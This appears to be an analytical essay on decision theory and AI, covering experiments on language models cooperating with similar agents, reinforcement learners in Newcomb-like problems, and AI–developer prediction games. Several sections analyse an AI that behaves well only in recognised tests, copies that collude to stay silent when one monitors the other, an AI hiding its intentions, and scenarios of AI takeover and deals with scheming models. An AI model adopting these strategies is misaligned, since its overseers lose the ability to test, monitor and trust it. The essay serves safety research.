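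The threshold in the prisoner's dilemma comes from checking both pure strategies. If both players cooperate, each gets 2. A player who considers defecting expects the other to join her with probability *b*, so defecting is worth:

*b* × 1 + (1 − *b*) × 3 = 3 − 2*b*

This is no better than 2 if *b* is at least ½, so cooperation is then stable. If both players defect, each gets 1, and switching to cooperation is worth:

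*b* × 2 + (1 − *b*) × 0 = 2*b*

This is no better than 1 if *b* is at most ½. Mutual defection is therefore the only equilibrium when *b* is below ½, and mutual cooperation is the only one when *b* is above ½. When *b* is exactly ½, a player gains nothing by switching from any mixture of cooperation and defection.

In the million-dollar game used for the psychological twins, the same calculation gives a threshold of 0.001, as the shared-procedure model did. The threshold is higher here because a player who cooperates loses 1 point and gives the other only 2. Kundu and colleagues raised the benefit to 5 points and then to 10, which lowers the threshold to 20% and then 10%. As expected, Gemini, DeepSeek and Gemma cooperated almost every time once the score reached a level between 10% and 30%. Multiplying all the original payoffs by 3 or 10 leaves the threshold at 50%, and it made no real difference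 to the models' choices.

In the original game, the models were generally more cautious than the theory recommends, reaching full cooperation at 60% to 80%. But the researchers had set the models' reasoning effort to "low" where they could. With high effort, Gemini switched sharply at about 50%, and it sometimes derived the threshold explicitly in its written reasoning.

At *b* = 0, the definition is the same as Nash's. At *b* = 1, the players must choose whichever strategy is best if everyone follows it, as Hofstadter thought they should. For values in between, the payoff from an equilibrium strategy in a two-player game is below that of the best shared strategy by at most (1 − *b*) times the game's payoff range. If *b* is 0.95 and payoffs range from 0 to 3, the shortfall is at most 0.15 points.

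Some games have no similarity equilibrium at certain values of *b*. In one game from the experiment, two sellers each choose a price from 2 to 5, and the seller with the lower price takes customers from the other. This game has no similarity equilibrium when *b* is between 0.4 and 0.5, because at every shared price a seller would gain by switching to a different price.

The theory also failed to predict what the models did in a game with three players. Each had one unit to keep or contribute, and the contributions grew by half before all three shared them equally. A contributor gets back half of her own unit, so she loses the other half. She gains half a unit for each other player who contributes, so her expected gain from their joining her is 2 × *b* × ½ = *b*. The threshold is again one half. Only Gemini contributed at high rates from 60% similarity upwards. DeepSeek and Gemma never contributed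 more than 42% of the time, and Claude Haiku stopped contributing. Kundu and colleagues suggest that the models may be responding to the chance that both of the others will join them, which is only a quarter at 50% similarity. But a player also gains if just one of them does.

The definition describes how models behave but doesn't show that they are right, and Kundu and colleagues accept that a causal decision theorist would reject it. It also takes *b* as given. An earlier paper, *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium*, modeled players who submit policies that respond to a signal of how different the two policies are, but did not settle how to measure that difference for real agents.

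### Similar in what way?

A high similarity score is a good reason to cooperate only if it is evidence of what the other agent will do in *this* game. Kundu and colleagues tested whether models notice this by telling them that the score came from one of ten sources. Some were plainly relevant, such as the set of Newcomb-like questions or earlier rounds of the same experiment. Others were much less relevant, such as a survey of everyday interests that asks how much one would like to drive a bus. Two sources were random coin tosses or die rolls that an outside process had generated and assigned to the agents.

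The source of the score made surprisingly little difference. Gemini and Claude Haiku cooperated in response to high scores from coin tosses and dice. Only DeepSeek and Gemma recognised these scores as noise, but they still cooperated about 25% and 67% of the time, respectively, when the random score reached 100%. In the first experiment, Gemini, Grok and Qwen had also cooperated when told only that a score existed but was unavailable.

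No decision theory recommends cooperating with another agent because your coin tosses matched. The match reveals nothing about how the other agent reasons, so it gives an EDT agent no evidence about what the other will choose and gives an LDT agent no reason to think they share a decision procedure. People make a similar mistake when they are more helpful to strangers who share their birthday. That models cooperate in this case weakens the main result, because part of the cooperation found there may be a response to the word "similar" or to a prompt that presents the score as a twist. It also means that someone could exploit such a model by showing it an invented score.

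The researchers then measured the similarity of five models by comparing their answers on four sets of questions, and had them play with these real similarity scores. Each player would average 2 points if all of them cooperated and 1 if all defected. Similarity scores based on moral dilemmas or personality questions were mostly high, and the players averaged about 1.72 points. Similarity scores based on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, were low because the models often gave different answers, and the players averaged only 1.02 points.

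Each model also judged for itself how similar another model was, after reading the other's answers and reasoning. These ratings were high even for the exam on which the answers had differed so much, and average payoffs there rose to 1.62. Reading the reasoning seems to have raised the ratings, since they fell when the models saw only the answers. Language models explain themselves in much the same style but can still make different choices, so reading another model's reasoning is a poor way to judge whether it will choose the same way.

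A model might also cooperate with copies of itself out of something like loyalty. A 2025 experiment by Long and Teplica found that models changed their contributions in a repeated public goods game when told that they were playing against the same model, identified by name. *Towards Predictive Models of Strategic Behaviour in Large Language Model Agents* (Za, Panos and Čuhel, 2026) separated the effect of identity from that of shared reasoning, using seven leading models and more than 200,000 decisions. Models cooperated as much with a stranger whose choices were correlated with theirs as with a correlated copy of themselves. Their cooperation depended on whether they expected the other player to reach the same conclusion.

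This fits EDT and LDT, under which a partner's name is irrelevant. Za and colleagues also found large differences between model families, which sometimes responded in opposite ways to the same instruction to be rational. This is unsurprising, since CDT and its rivals have different standards for what is rational. After calibrating on 5 to 10 test scenarios, the researchers could predict about half of the variation in a model's behaviour in new ones.

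### What would an agent learn from rewards?

The models in these experiments could have picked up their reasoning from philosophy texts. An agent may also learn how to treat predictors through *reinforcement learning*, in which a program tries actions, receives numerical rewards and becomes more likely to choose the actions that brought higher rewards.

In the usual version of Newcomb's problem, the predictor is right about each act 99% of the time. A learner that plays repeatedly would earn an average of $990,000 when it takes one box and $11,000 when it takes both, so it would learn to take one. In an early experiment, reported in *Reinforcement Learning in Conflicting Environments for Autonomous Vehicles*, Meyer, Feldmaier and Shen (2016) found that standard algorithms settled on the act with the highest expected utility.

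Bell, Linsefors and colleagues (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, studied a predictor that knows the learner's *policy*. When the learner acts at random, the predictor knows the probability of each action but not which one the learner will take. They think this is more realistic for AI than a predictor that foresees every action, because someone with a program's source code can work out how likely it is to do something without being able to foresee its random numbers.

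In their version, the opaque box holds 10 or nothing and the other box holds 5. Suppose the learner takes one box with probability *x*, so that the predictor fills the opaque box with probability *x*. The average rewards are:

One box: 10*x*

Both boxes: 10*x* + 5

Taking both boxes earns 5 more than taking one, whatever *x* is, so the learner takes both more and more often. But its average reward is *x* × 10*x* + (1 − *x*) × (10*x* + 5) = 5 + 5*x*, which falls as *x* falls. The learner ends up always taking both boxes and earning 5, although always taking one box would have earned 10.

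Bell and colleagues study *value-based* learners, which estimate what each action is worth and increasingly choose the one with the highest estimate. They prove that if such a learner keeps trying every action and settles on a policy, that policy must be *ratifiable*, meaning that, given that the agent follows the policy, no action would earn more than the ones it takes. Taking one box is not ratifiable, because an agent with that policy would earn more by taking both. A learner that stopped experimenting early could still settle on one box, because it would never discover this.

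Some learners never settle on a policy. In Death in Damascus, the only ratifiable policy is to choose each city half the time. One common type of learner takes the action it currently rates highest, except when it tries one at random, which it does less and less often. It therefore can't stay at that policy.

The result also applies when a learner plays a symmetric game against a copy of itself. Its policy is then ratifiable exactly when the two copies are in a Nash equilibrium. In the prisoner's dilemma, a value-based learner playing its copy can therefore settle only on defection. It compares its two moves while the copy's policy stays fixed, as a CDT agent does.

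Bell and colleagues think such situations are common. A self-driving car that drives carefully on randomly chosen days may have fewer accidents and lose little time. But if other drivers learn that cars of this type are always careful, they cut in front of these cars more often, so a policy of driving carefully has different results from driving carefully once.

These theorems don't directly predict what a language model will do, because developers train it mostly to predict text and often reward it for answers that people approve of. Oesterheld (2019) studied agents that try to maximise a score from an overseer. If the overseer bases the score on an action's expected utility, the agent's behaviour can depend on both its own decision theory and the one the overseer uses to calculate that utility. A model could similarly learn to recommend one box because its raters liked that answer, without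 losing money to a predictor.

Later work has looked for agents that do better when the environment depends on their policy. *Extending Environments to Measure Self-reflection in Reinforcement Learning* (Alexander, Castaneda and colleagues) considers environments that can simulate the agent and respond to what it *would* do. To perform well in them, an agent usually has to take its own hypothetical behaviour into account. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) presents a small working agent for Newcomb-like problems. The agent's beliefs can include several possible ways the environment depends on its policy, and it plans for the worst expected result among them. It evaluates whole policies, as updateless decision theory recommends, but needs no theory of logical counterfactuals to do so.

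### Predicting oneself along with others

Bell's learner in effect treats its own choice as no evidence about anyone else's. A language model may not start out this way, because it learns to predict whole documents and conversations, including the parts it will write itself.

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), by Alexander Meulemans and colleagues, develops a theory of *embedded* agents, which treat themselves as part of the world they are modelling. An embedded agent is uncertain about both its own future behaviour and that of other agents, and its beliefs about the two can be linked. If it thinks that similar agents act similarly, learning what it plans to do changes what it expects a similar agent to do. The paper shows that such agents can have good reason to cooperate in the twin prisoner's dilemma.

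A second paper by Meulemans, Wołczyk and colleagues, *A game theory for foundation models shows new paths to rational cooperation* (2026), applies the theory to agents built on large AI models. When these agents planned optimally in simple social dilemmas, they consistently reached stable cooperation, where standard game theory predicts defection. They received no similarity score and had to infer how alike they were from a record of earlier play.

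In some of the experiments, the record showed how the two agents had played each other, so any cooperation could have been ordinary reciprocity. In others, it showed how each had played against the same scripted characters. Cooperation in those experiments is better evidence of reasoning from similarity, because an agent can't reciprocate with a partner it has never met. A record of play in similar games is also a much better reason to cooperate than a coin toss.

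Meulemans and colleagues propose the *embedded equilibrium* as a replacement for the Nash equilibrium. An embedded agent does not know exactly which algorithm it is running, so it can treat its own deliberation as evidence. If it finds itself deciding to cooperate, it becomes more confident that a similar partner will too. This reasoning is closer to evidential decision theory (EDT) than to functional decision theory (FDT).

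### Evidential or logical?

Cooperating with similar agents fits EDT as well as LDT, because the two theories recommend the same move when the agents are similar in how they decide. So none of the experiments described so far can show that a model follows LDT.

A better test would combine the twin game with cases where the two theories disagree, such as the termite letter and the transparent version of Newcomb's problem, where the agent can see that the box is full.

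| Case | CDT | EDT | LDT (UDT or FDT) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma against a twin | Defect | Cooperate | Cooperate |
| Transparent boxes, both full | Take both | Take both | Take one |
| Termite letter | Refuse | Pay | Refuse |

A model that cooperated with its twin, left the $1,000 beside the full box and refused to pay after the letter would fit LDT. One that cooperated, took both boxes and paid would fit EDT. Researchers should test the same model on all three cases many times, because a single answer could have other causes. For example, a model might refuse to pay because the letter looks like a scam.

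The tester would have to change the stories and the numbers, since language models are trained on a good deal of text about Newcomb's problem and might repeat a familiar answer. The first questions should check that the model understands how the letter's sender decides whom to write to. Having the model make an actual choice with points at stake would also be better than asking for its opinion.

If the tester in the transparent case predicts a model's choice by running it on the same prompt beforehand, a model with that information might reason that it could be in the trial run. Even CDT can then recommend taking one box, as it did for Neal's participant. The tester could avoid this problem by forecasting from the model's past answers to similar questions.

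Even the full pattern wouldn't show that a model follows FDT, because an *updateless* EDT agent, which conditions on its whole policy before it sees anything, makes the same three choices. To tell the two apart, the tester would need something like the smoking lesion. For example, the tested model and another model might often make the same move because training left both with a habit of picking whichever option comes first, even though the other model ignores the payoffs entirely. An FDT agent would defect, since the other model's habit doesn't depend on the agent's reasoning. An evidential agent might cooperate, but if it could detect the habit in itself, it would defect too (the tickle defence).

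## What follows when an AI and its developers predict each other?

A developer who tests an AI before releasing it is forecasting its behaviour, and the AI may know this. In 2015, Soares and Fallenstein cited such situations as a reason for AI researchers to study decision theory. They imagined an AI in a prisoner's dilemma with its programmers, who know its workings well enough to forecast its move with 90% accuracy. Each side gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, and a lone defector gets 3 while the other side gets nothing. Suppose the programmers cooperate only when they forecast that the AI will. The AI's expected payoff is then 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 if it cooperates and 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.2 if it defects. An LDT agent therefore cooperates, while a CDT agent defects because its move cannot change the forecast.

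Soares and Fallenstein argue that good test results are not enough, because an AI may later face situations that nobody thought to test. They mention an experiment in which an evolutionary search had to design an oscillating circuit. The search would have designed one on a simulated circuit board, but on a real board it turned the tracks into a makeshift radio that picked up signals from nearby computers. Developers who want confidence beyond the test conditions need to understand why an AI decides well.

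Developers also can't count on the AI to repair its own decision theory. *Retro blackmail* is a variant of the case in which a researcher demands $100 million from a trading program to prevent a $150 million loss. In this variant, the program can bind itself to refuse before the researcher decides whether to make the threat. The researcher uses a copy of the program's original code to predict whether it will do so.

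A CDT program declines to bind itself, because nothing it does now affects a forecast based on the old code. If it is sure the researcher will predict that it pays, it would give up $49 million to avoid being bound to refuse, since refusing would cost it $50 million more than paying. An LDT program binds itself, because it expects the forecast to match what it decides. Anyone who has an AI's original code could put it in this position.

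### The developer as predictor

Suppose an AI promises to do something for its developer after deployment, meaning after the developer puts it to use. The developer cannot enforce the promise. Being deployed is worth *b* to the AI, and keeping the promise costs it *c*. The developer deploys the AI with probability *p*₁ if it is an AI that would keep the promise, and with probability *p*₀ if it is one that would not. The two policies are worth:

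Keep: *p*₁ × (*b* − *c*)

Break: *p*₀ × *b*

Keeping the promise is the better policy when *p*₁*b* − *p*₁*c* is more than *p*₀*b*, that is, when:

(*p*₁ − *p*₀) × *b* > *p*₁ × *c*

The left side is what the AI gains from a higher chance of deployment, and the right side is what it expects to lose. Let *b* be 100, *c* be 10 and *p*₁ be 0.6.

| | *p*₀ = 0.50 | *p*₀ = 0.55 |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the promise | 0.6 × 90 = 54 | 0.6 × 90 = 54 |
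| Break the promise | 0.50 × 100 = 50 | 0.55 × 100 = 55 |
| Better policy | Keep | Break |

The answer changes at *p*₀ = 0.54. In both columns the developer is less likely to deploy a promise-breaker, but when *p*₀ is 0.55 the difference is too small to make keeping the promise better than breaking it. Nor does it become better just because the developer trusts AIs more in general. If *p*₁ and *p*₀ are both 0.9, breaking the promise is worth 90 and keeping it is worth 81.

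Once deployed, a CDT or EDT agent breaks the promise at any of these numbers, as it would with the driver in Parfit's hitchhiker. An LDT agent keeps it only if the developer's forecast tracks what the agent's decision procedure would output after deployment. So a developer can't rely on an AI's promise just because the AI follows LDT. If the developer deploys every AI that seems to follow LDT, those AIs have no reason to keep their promises.

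Tests can provide the tracking only if the AI sometimes fails to recognise them. An AI that can always tell a test from real use can adopt the policy "keep promises in tests and break them afterwards", and the developer will deploy it as readily as an honest one. Suppose the AI mistakes a test for real use with probability *m*, and the developer rejects any AI that breaks a promise in a test. Then *p*₀ is (1 − *m*) × *p*₁, and keeping the promise is better for the AI when *m* × *b* is more than *c*. With the numbers above, *m* has to exceed 10%. If the AI mistakes each test for real use 5% of the time, independently of the others, two tests give a 9.75% chance of catching it and three give 14.3%. So two tests are too few to make keeping the promise the better choice, but three are enough. In practice, tests tend to resemble one another, so an AI that recognises one will probably recognise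 the next, and extra tests add less than they do in this example.

An AI can also predict its developers, but the better predictor does not always do better. Soares and Fallenstein describe a game by Vladimir Slepnev in which a human and an AI each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player gets that many dollars. Otherwise, both get nothing. The AI can simulate the human completely and follows the proof-based version of UDT. The human knows only that the AI is a powerful predictor, and so writes 9. The AI foresees this and writes 1, so the human gets $9 and the AI gets $1. The human, who knows less, has in effect moved first, as in the commitment races.

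### Would a powerful AI spare people?

Some people have hoped that an AI that took over the world might leave humanity a planet or a few stars if it followed LDT, because LDT agents cooperate with one another. Soares argued against this in 2022, on the grounds that an LDT agent cooperates only when doing so gets it more of what it wants. For example, if someone fills Newcomb's opaque box without making any prediction, an LDT agent takes both boxes.

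In Soares's standard example, an AI wants only paperclips, and its developers can keep it locked up. They release it in return for a promise of half the universe. After a glance at its code, they think there is an even chance that it will keep its promise, and they expect a quarter of the universe on average to be better than what they would get from the next AI. They would have reached the same conclusion about an AI that was going to break its promise. In the model, *p*₀ therefore equals *p*₁, so the AI keeps everything. Handing over half would make *c* half of *b*, so keeping the promise would be better for the AI only if the developers were less than half as likely to release an AI that would break its promise as one that would keep it.

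To be that discriminating, the developers would have to understand how the AI will decide long after it has become far more capable than they are. The AI has a reason to make itself easy to understand, but a stronger reason to *seem* easy to understand while hiding something. The developers would also need to specify what they want precisely enough for the AI to provide it. Soares thinks that anyone who could do all this could more easily build an AI that wanted to help people.

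In the model, a smaller share for people requires developers to be less good at telling honest AIs from cheats, so perhaps people could at least get one star. Soares puts a star system at about 10⁻²⁴ of the resources within reach, and surely developers are better than that at telling the two apart. He answers that they would have to be able to tell what *this* AI would do. An AI that could study the people who released it might become almost certain that they had looked for signs of its intentions in the wrong place. It could then follow a policy of giving resources only to people who had looked in the right place.

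This is a convincing case against expecting gifts from LDT. It leaves open whether someone else might pay the AI to spare people.

### Payment from a world where people succeed

David Matolcsi proposes rewarding an unaligned AI for sparing humanity in *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* (2024). Suppose humanity settles much of the universe after building an AI that shares its goals. Humanity could then run many simulations of societies that are about to build advanced AI. In some of them, an AI with other goals takes over. If that AI binds itself never to harm the people on its simulated Earth, the simulators reveal themselves and give it ten real planets. If it doesn't, the most it can expect is a computer to run on. The AI has to bind itself before it becomes capable enough to work out whether its world is real.

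An AI that takes over the real Earth then has to consider that it may be in one of these simulations. Let *s* be the probability it gives to this. If it spares Earth, it gains ten planets with probability *s* and loses one with probability 1 − *s*, so it should spare Earth if *s* is more than 1/11, or about 9%. With a reward of 1,000 planets, *s* would only have to exceed about 0.1%.

The AI could spare humanity by giving up even less than a planet. In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, Yudkowsky calculates that an AI capturing the rest of the Sun's output would give up only about 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of it by leaving Earth its sunlight. He compares this to asking Bernard Arnault for $77 of his $170 billion, which Arnault would not hand over. *Alignment by default* replies that the AI would surely assign a higher probability than that to being in a simulation that tests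 whether it spares its creators. But that comparison works only if passing the test is worth as much to the AI as everything it could get in the real world. If the reward is ten planets, the probability has to be far higher to make sparing Earth worthwhile.

The AI may lose more from the delay than from giving up the planet, since the fastest way to expand might make Earth uninhabitable. Matolcsi cites the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate that each year of delay puts about three galaxies permanently out of reach. That is around one part in five billion of the reachable universe. Matolcsi thinks the simulators would have enough resources to compensate the AI for this loss too.

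None of this requires the AI to follow LDT. A CDT agent that may be in a simulation can spare people because doing so would *cause* the simulators to reward it, much as Neal's participant took one box. An LDT agent could spare people even if it knew it was not in a simulation, because survivors elsewhere predict its choice and would give it something it values in return. This kind of exchange without contact is called *acausal trade*. For this reason, Soares replied that the simulations are unnecessary and that the AI would not be fooled. For him, the question is whether the survivors could offer enough. Matolcsi largely agrees about an ideal agent but doubts that the first AI to take over will be one.

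How much survivors can offer in trade depends on how often civilisations like ours succeed. Soares points out that giving humanity a 20% chance of survival doesn't mean thinking it survives in 20% of the future branches in the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics. The outcome may already be nearly settled, even though nobody knows which way. If people headed for failure would need 75 quantum coin tosses to go their way to succeed, survivors make up about one part in 4 × 10²² of the branches. Even by offering everything they had, those survivors could hardly secure one star for the people who failed.

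Matolcsi and another commenter answer that chance events determine which children are born, and that if one researcher's work lowers the risk by even one part in ten billion, a few such events matter far more than Soares's figure allows. Soares accepts that 75 events would very likely be enough if they began 50 years ago. But survivors from a branch that split off so early would have many lost populations to rescue and less reason to care about ours, and other AIs might outbid them.

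The survivors would also need a motive. They would already be safe, and giving up ten planets for each one saved is a bad trade for anyone who wants as many flourishing planets as possible. Like the agent who meets Omega, they would be giving something up because of a danger they now know they escaped. Matolcsi promises to make the trade and hopes others will too. One commenter objects that a person today can't bind their far-future self, any more than a child can oblige the adult they will become to spend a fortune on comic books.

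Matolcsi rejects threats mainly on moral grounds, and adds that a smart AI might not give in to them anyway. The simulated AIs are supposed to end up glad to have existed, whatever they choose. However, an AI that had taken over could run its own simulations to reassure younger AIs that they need not spare anyone, and other simulators might reward different behaviour. Matolcsi also accepts that an AI might kill a great many people while taking over, even if it meant to spare the rest. The proposal gives some reason to think a powerful AI might not kill everyone, but it is unreliable because every probability in it is a guess.

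### Honest deals with weaker AIs

An AI that can't take over has more reason to bargain. Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* (2025), from a non-profit that works on AI safety, tells of a fictional AI called CoCo-Q that secretly has goals its developers did not intend. It never sees a good enough chance to take over, so they never find out. In December 2028 they deploy a more capable successor, which has the same kind of problem and does take over. A deal with CoCo-Q might have exposed the danger in time. Buck Shlegeris, one of the three writers, explains in *Linkpost* (2025) that AIs too weak to take over may have no better option than such a deal. MacAskill has made a similar point, according to Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?*

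*Proposal for making credible commitments to AIs* (Nardo, 2025) describes a typical deal in which an AI works safely for a fixed term, such as 2026 to 2028. People pay it later if they can verify that it complied and that it would spend the payment acceptably. Nardo separates how to make the promise credible from whether a credible promise would change what the AI does.

The developer's temptation to cheat has the same form as the AI's. Let *B* be what the AI's help is worth to the developer and *C* the promised payment. The AI accepts an honest offer with probability *q*₁ and a false one with probability *q*₀. Making an honest offer is the better policy for the developer when:

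(*q*₁ − *q*₀) × *B* > *q*₁ × *C*

If the AI can't tell honest offers from false ones, *q*₁ equals *q*₀, and a developer who cares only about this deal does better by lying. An AI that realizes this has good reason to refuse. Developers who value their reputation, or who think they owe AIs honesty, have further reasons to keep the deal, but the AI would have to know this about them to rely on it.

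It is hard for an AI to know whether its developers are being honest with it. Lukas Finnveden argues in Redwood Research's *Being honest with AIs* (2025) that people can easily mislead an AI because they control much of what it sees. Finnveden suggests that developers decide in advance which subjects they may want to make honest deals about, and then never deceive AIs about those subjects.

Forethought's *A draft honesty policy for credible communication with AI systems* turns this into rules a company could adopt. The company would reserve a pair of tags for statements it vouches for and strip the tags from everything users type. An officer would review every use of the tags each quarter. The company would also keep the weights of deployed models (the numbers that training produces) so that it could compensate a model later. Later models would train on public discussion of the policy, which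 would give them evidence that the policy was real. A company could fake that evidence, but Forethought thinks advanced models might be able to tell.

Honest deals and good tests still conflict under the draft. A developer needs tests that an AI mistakes for real situations to make *p*₁ − *p*₀ large, but also needs the AI to recognise a real offer to make *q*₁ − *q*₀ large. Each convincing fake offer makes later AIs more suspicious of real ones. Forethought would therefore allow most deceptive experiments but forbid false offers of cooperation to models that don't have the honesty policy in mind, with an exception for some models that must withstand any input.

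Some deals need much less trust. *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* treats a deal's value as roughly the product of what each side gains and how far each can believe the other. A generous offer can partly make up for low credibility. An AI that gives a promise a 10% chance of being kept would need an offer about ten times as large as one it fully trusted. But if any factor is zero, there is no deal. The essay recommends exchanges that both sides can check and complete soon, such as an AI showing that it had been underperforming on purpose and being paid at once.

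Deals can also fail because the people negotiating have too little to offer. A safety group has no authority over a company's model, and nobody alive can commit the resources of future generations. If AI progress is very fast, there may also be almost no time between when developers can fully control an AI without a deal and when AI is too powerful to want one.

### When copies cooperate with each other

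Cooperation between AIs is good for the AIs involved, but it may harm other people. In the story behind the prisoner's dilemma, the players are two suspects, and the police want them to betray each other. Kundu and colleagues prove that exact copies reasoning in the way they describe settle on the shared strategy with the highest total payoff, but that total includes only the players' payoffs. Two shopping agents that both hold out for a high price, each expecting the other to do the same, are cooperating at their customers' expense.

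This matters for safety if a developer has one copy of a model check the work of another. Suppose both copies have a goal that the developer doesn't share, and each can either report the other or stay silent. Both get 2 if they stay silent and 1 if they report each other. If only one reports, the developer rewards it with *w* and the other gets nothing. In a similarity equilibrium, where each copy expects the other to follow any switch with probability *β*, silence is stable if:

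2 ≥ *β* × 1 + (1 − *β*) × *w*

With a reward of 3, silence is stable once *β* reaches 0.5. A reward of 11 raises the threshold to 0.9. But if *β* is 1, no reward for reporting alone will make silence unstable, because an exact copy never expects to report alone. The developer would have to make *mutual* reporting worth more than mutual silence.

Copies that reason this way do not have to communicate, so a developer could not rely on finding messages between them. Using a different model as the checker should lower *β*, although models from different companies also make similar choices. The experiments on similarity scores are only weak evidence about whether copies would work together against a user, because the researchers told the models to maximise their own points in a game.

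### Should developers choose a model's decision theory?

Leaving the choice to the AI is risky, because an AI judges possible changes by the theory it already has. The CDT program facing retro blackmail had every chance to improve itself and preferred not to. But each theory a developer might choose has drawbacks:

| | CDT | LDT |
|---|---|---|
| Unenforced promises after deployment | Breaks them | Keeps them if the developer's forecast tracks its choice well enough |
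| Threats from outsiders who can predict it | Gives in | Mostly resists |
| Threats from its own developer | Gives in | Mostly resists |
| Working with copies against the developer | Less likely in a single encounter | More likely |

The entries assume that the AI cares only about its own goals. Its ability to coordinate with copies and resist threats is mostly an advantage if it shares its developers' goals, but makes it harder to control if it doesn't. Developers who aren't sure which kind of AI they have built therefore have some reason to prefer CDT for now, even if LDT would be the better theory for an AI with good goals.

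Developers may be able to get reliable promises without LDT. An AI that *values* keeping its word will keep it even under CDT, and Schwarz prefers this kind of remedy. DiGiovanni argues, in a comment on *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, that an agent may keep commitments that causally affect other people's forecasts without acting like an LDT agent elsewhere. In a one-off counterfactual mugging, for example, paying is only a cost, so he expects competition to work against agents that pay.

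A mistaken choice could also be permanent. One commenter on Matolcsi's essay still thinks UDT is better than any other specific approach but no longer fully endorses it, and is even more strongly against building it into AIs. People who follow UDT can change their minds if philosophers find something better, but an AI that approves of UDT by UDT's own standards might never do so.

AI companies have said little in public about which decision theory they want their models to follow. Anthropic's evaluation of Claude Opus 4.7, quoted by Kundu and colleagues, reports a trend towards EDT as an observation, not a goal. A company that did set such a goal would find it hard to check whether its models met it, because small changes in wording can reverse what some models do in the same game.
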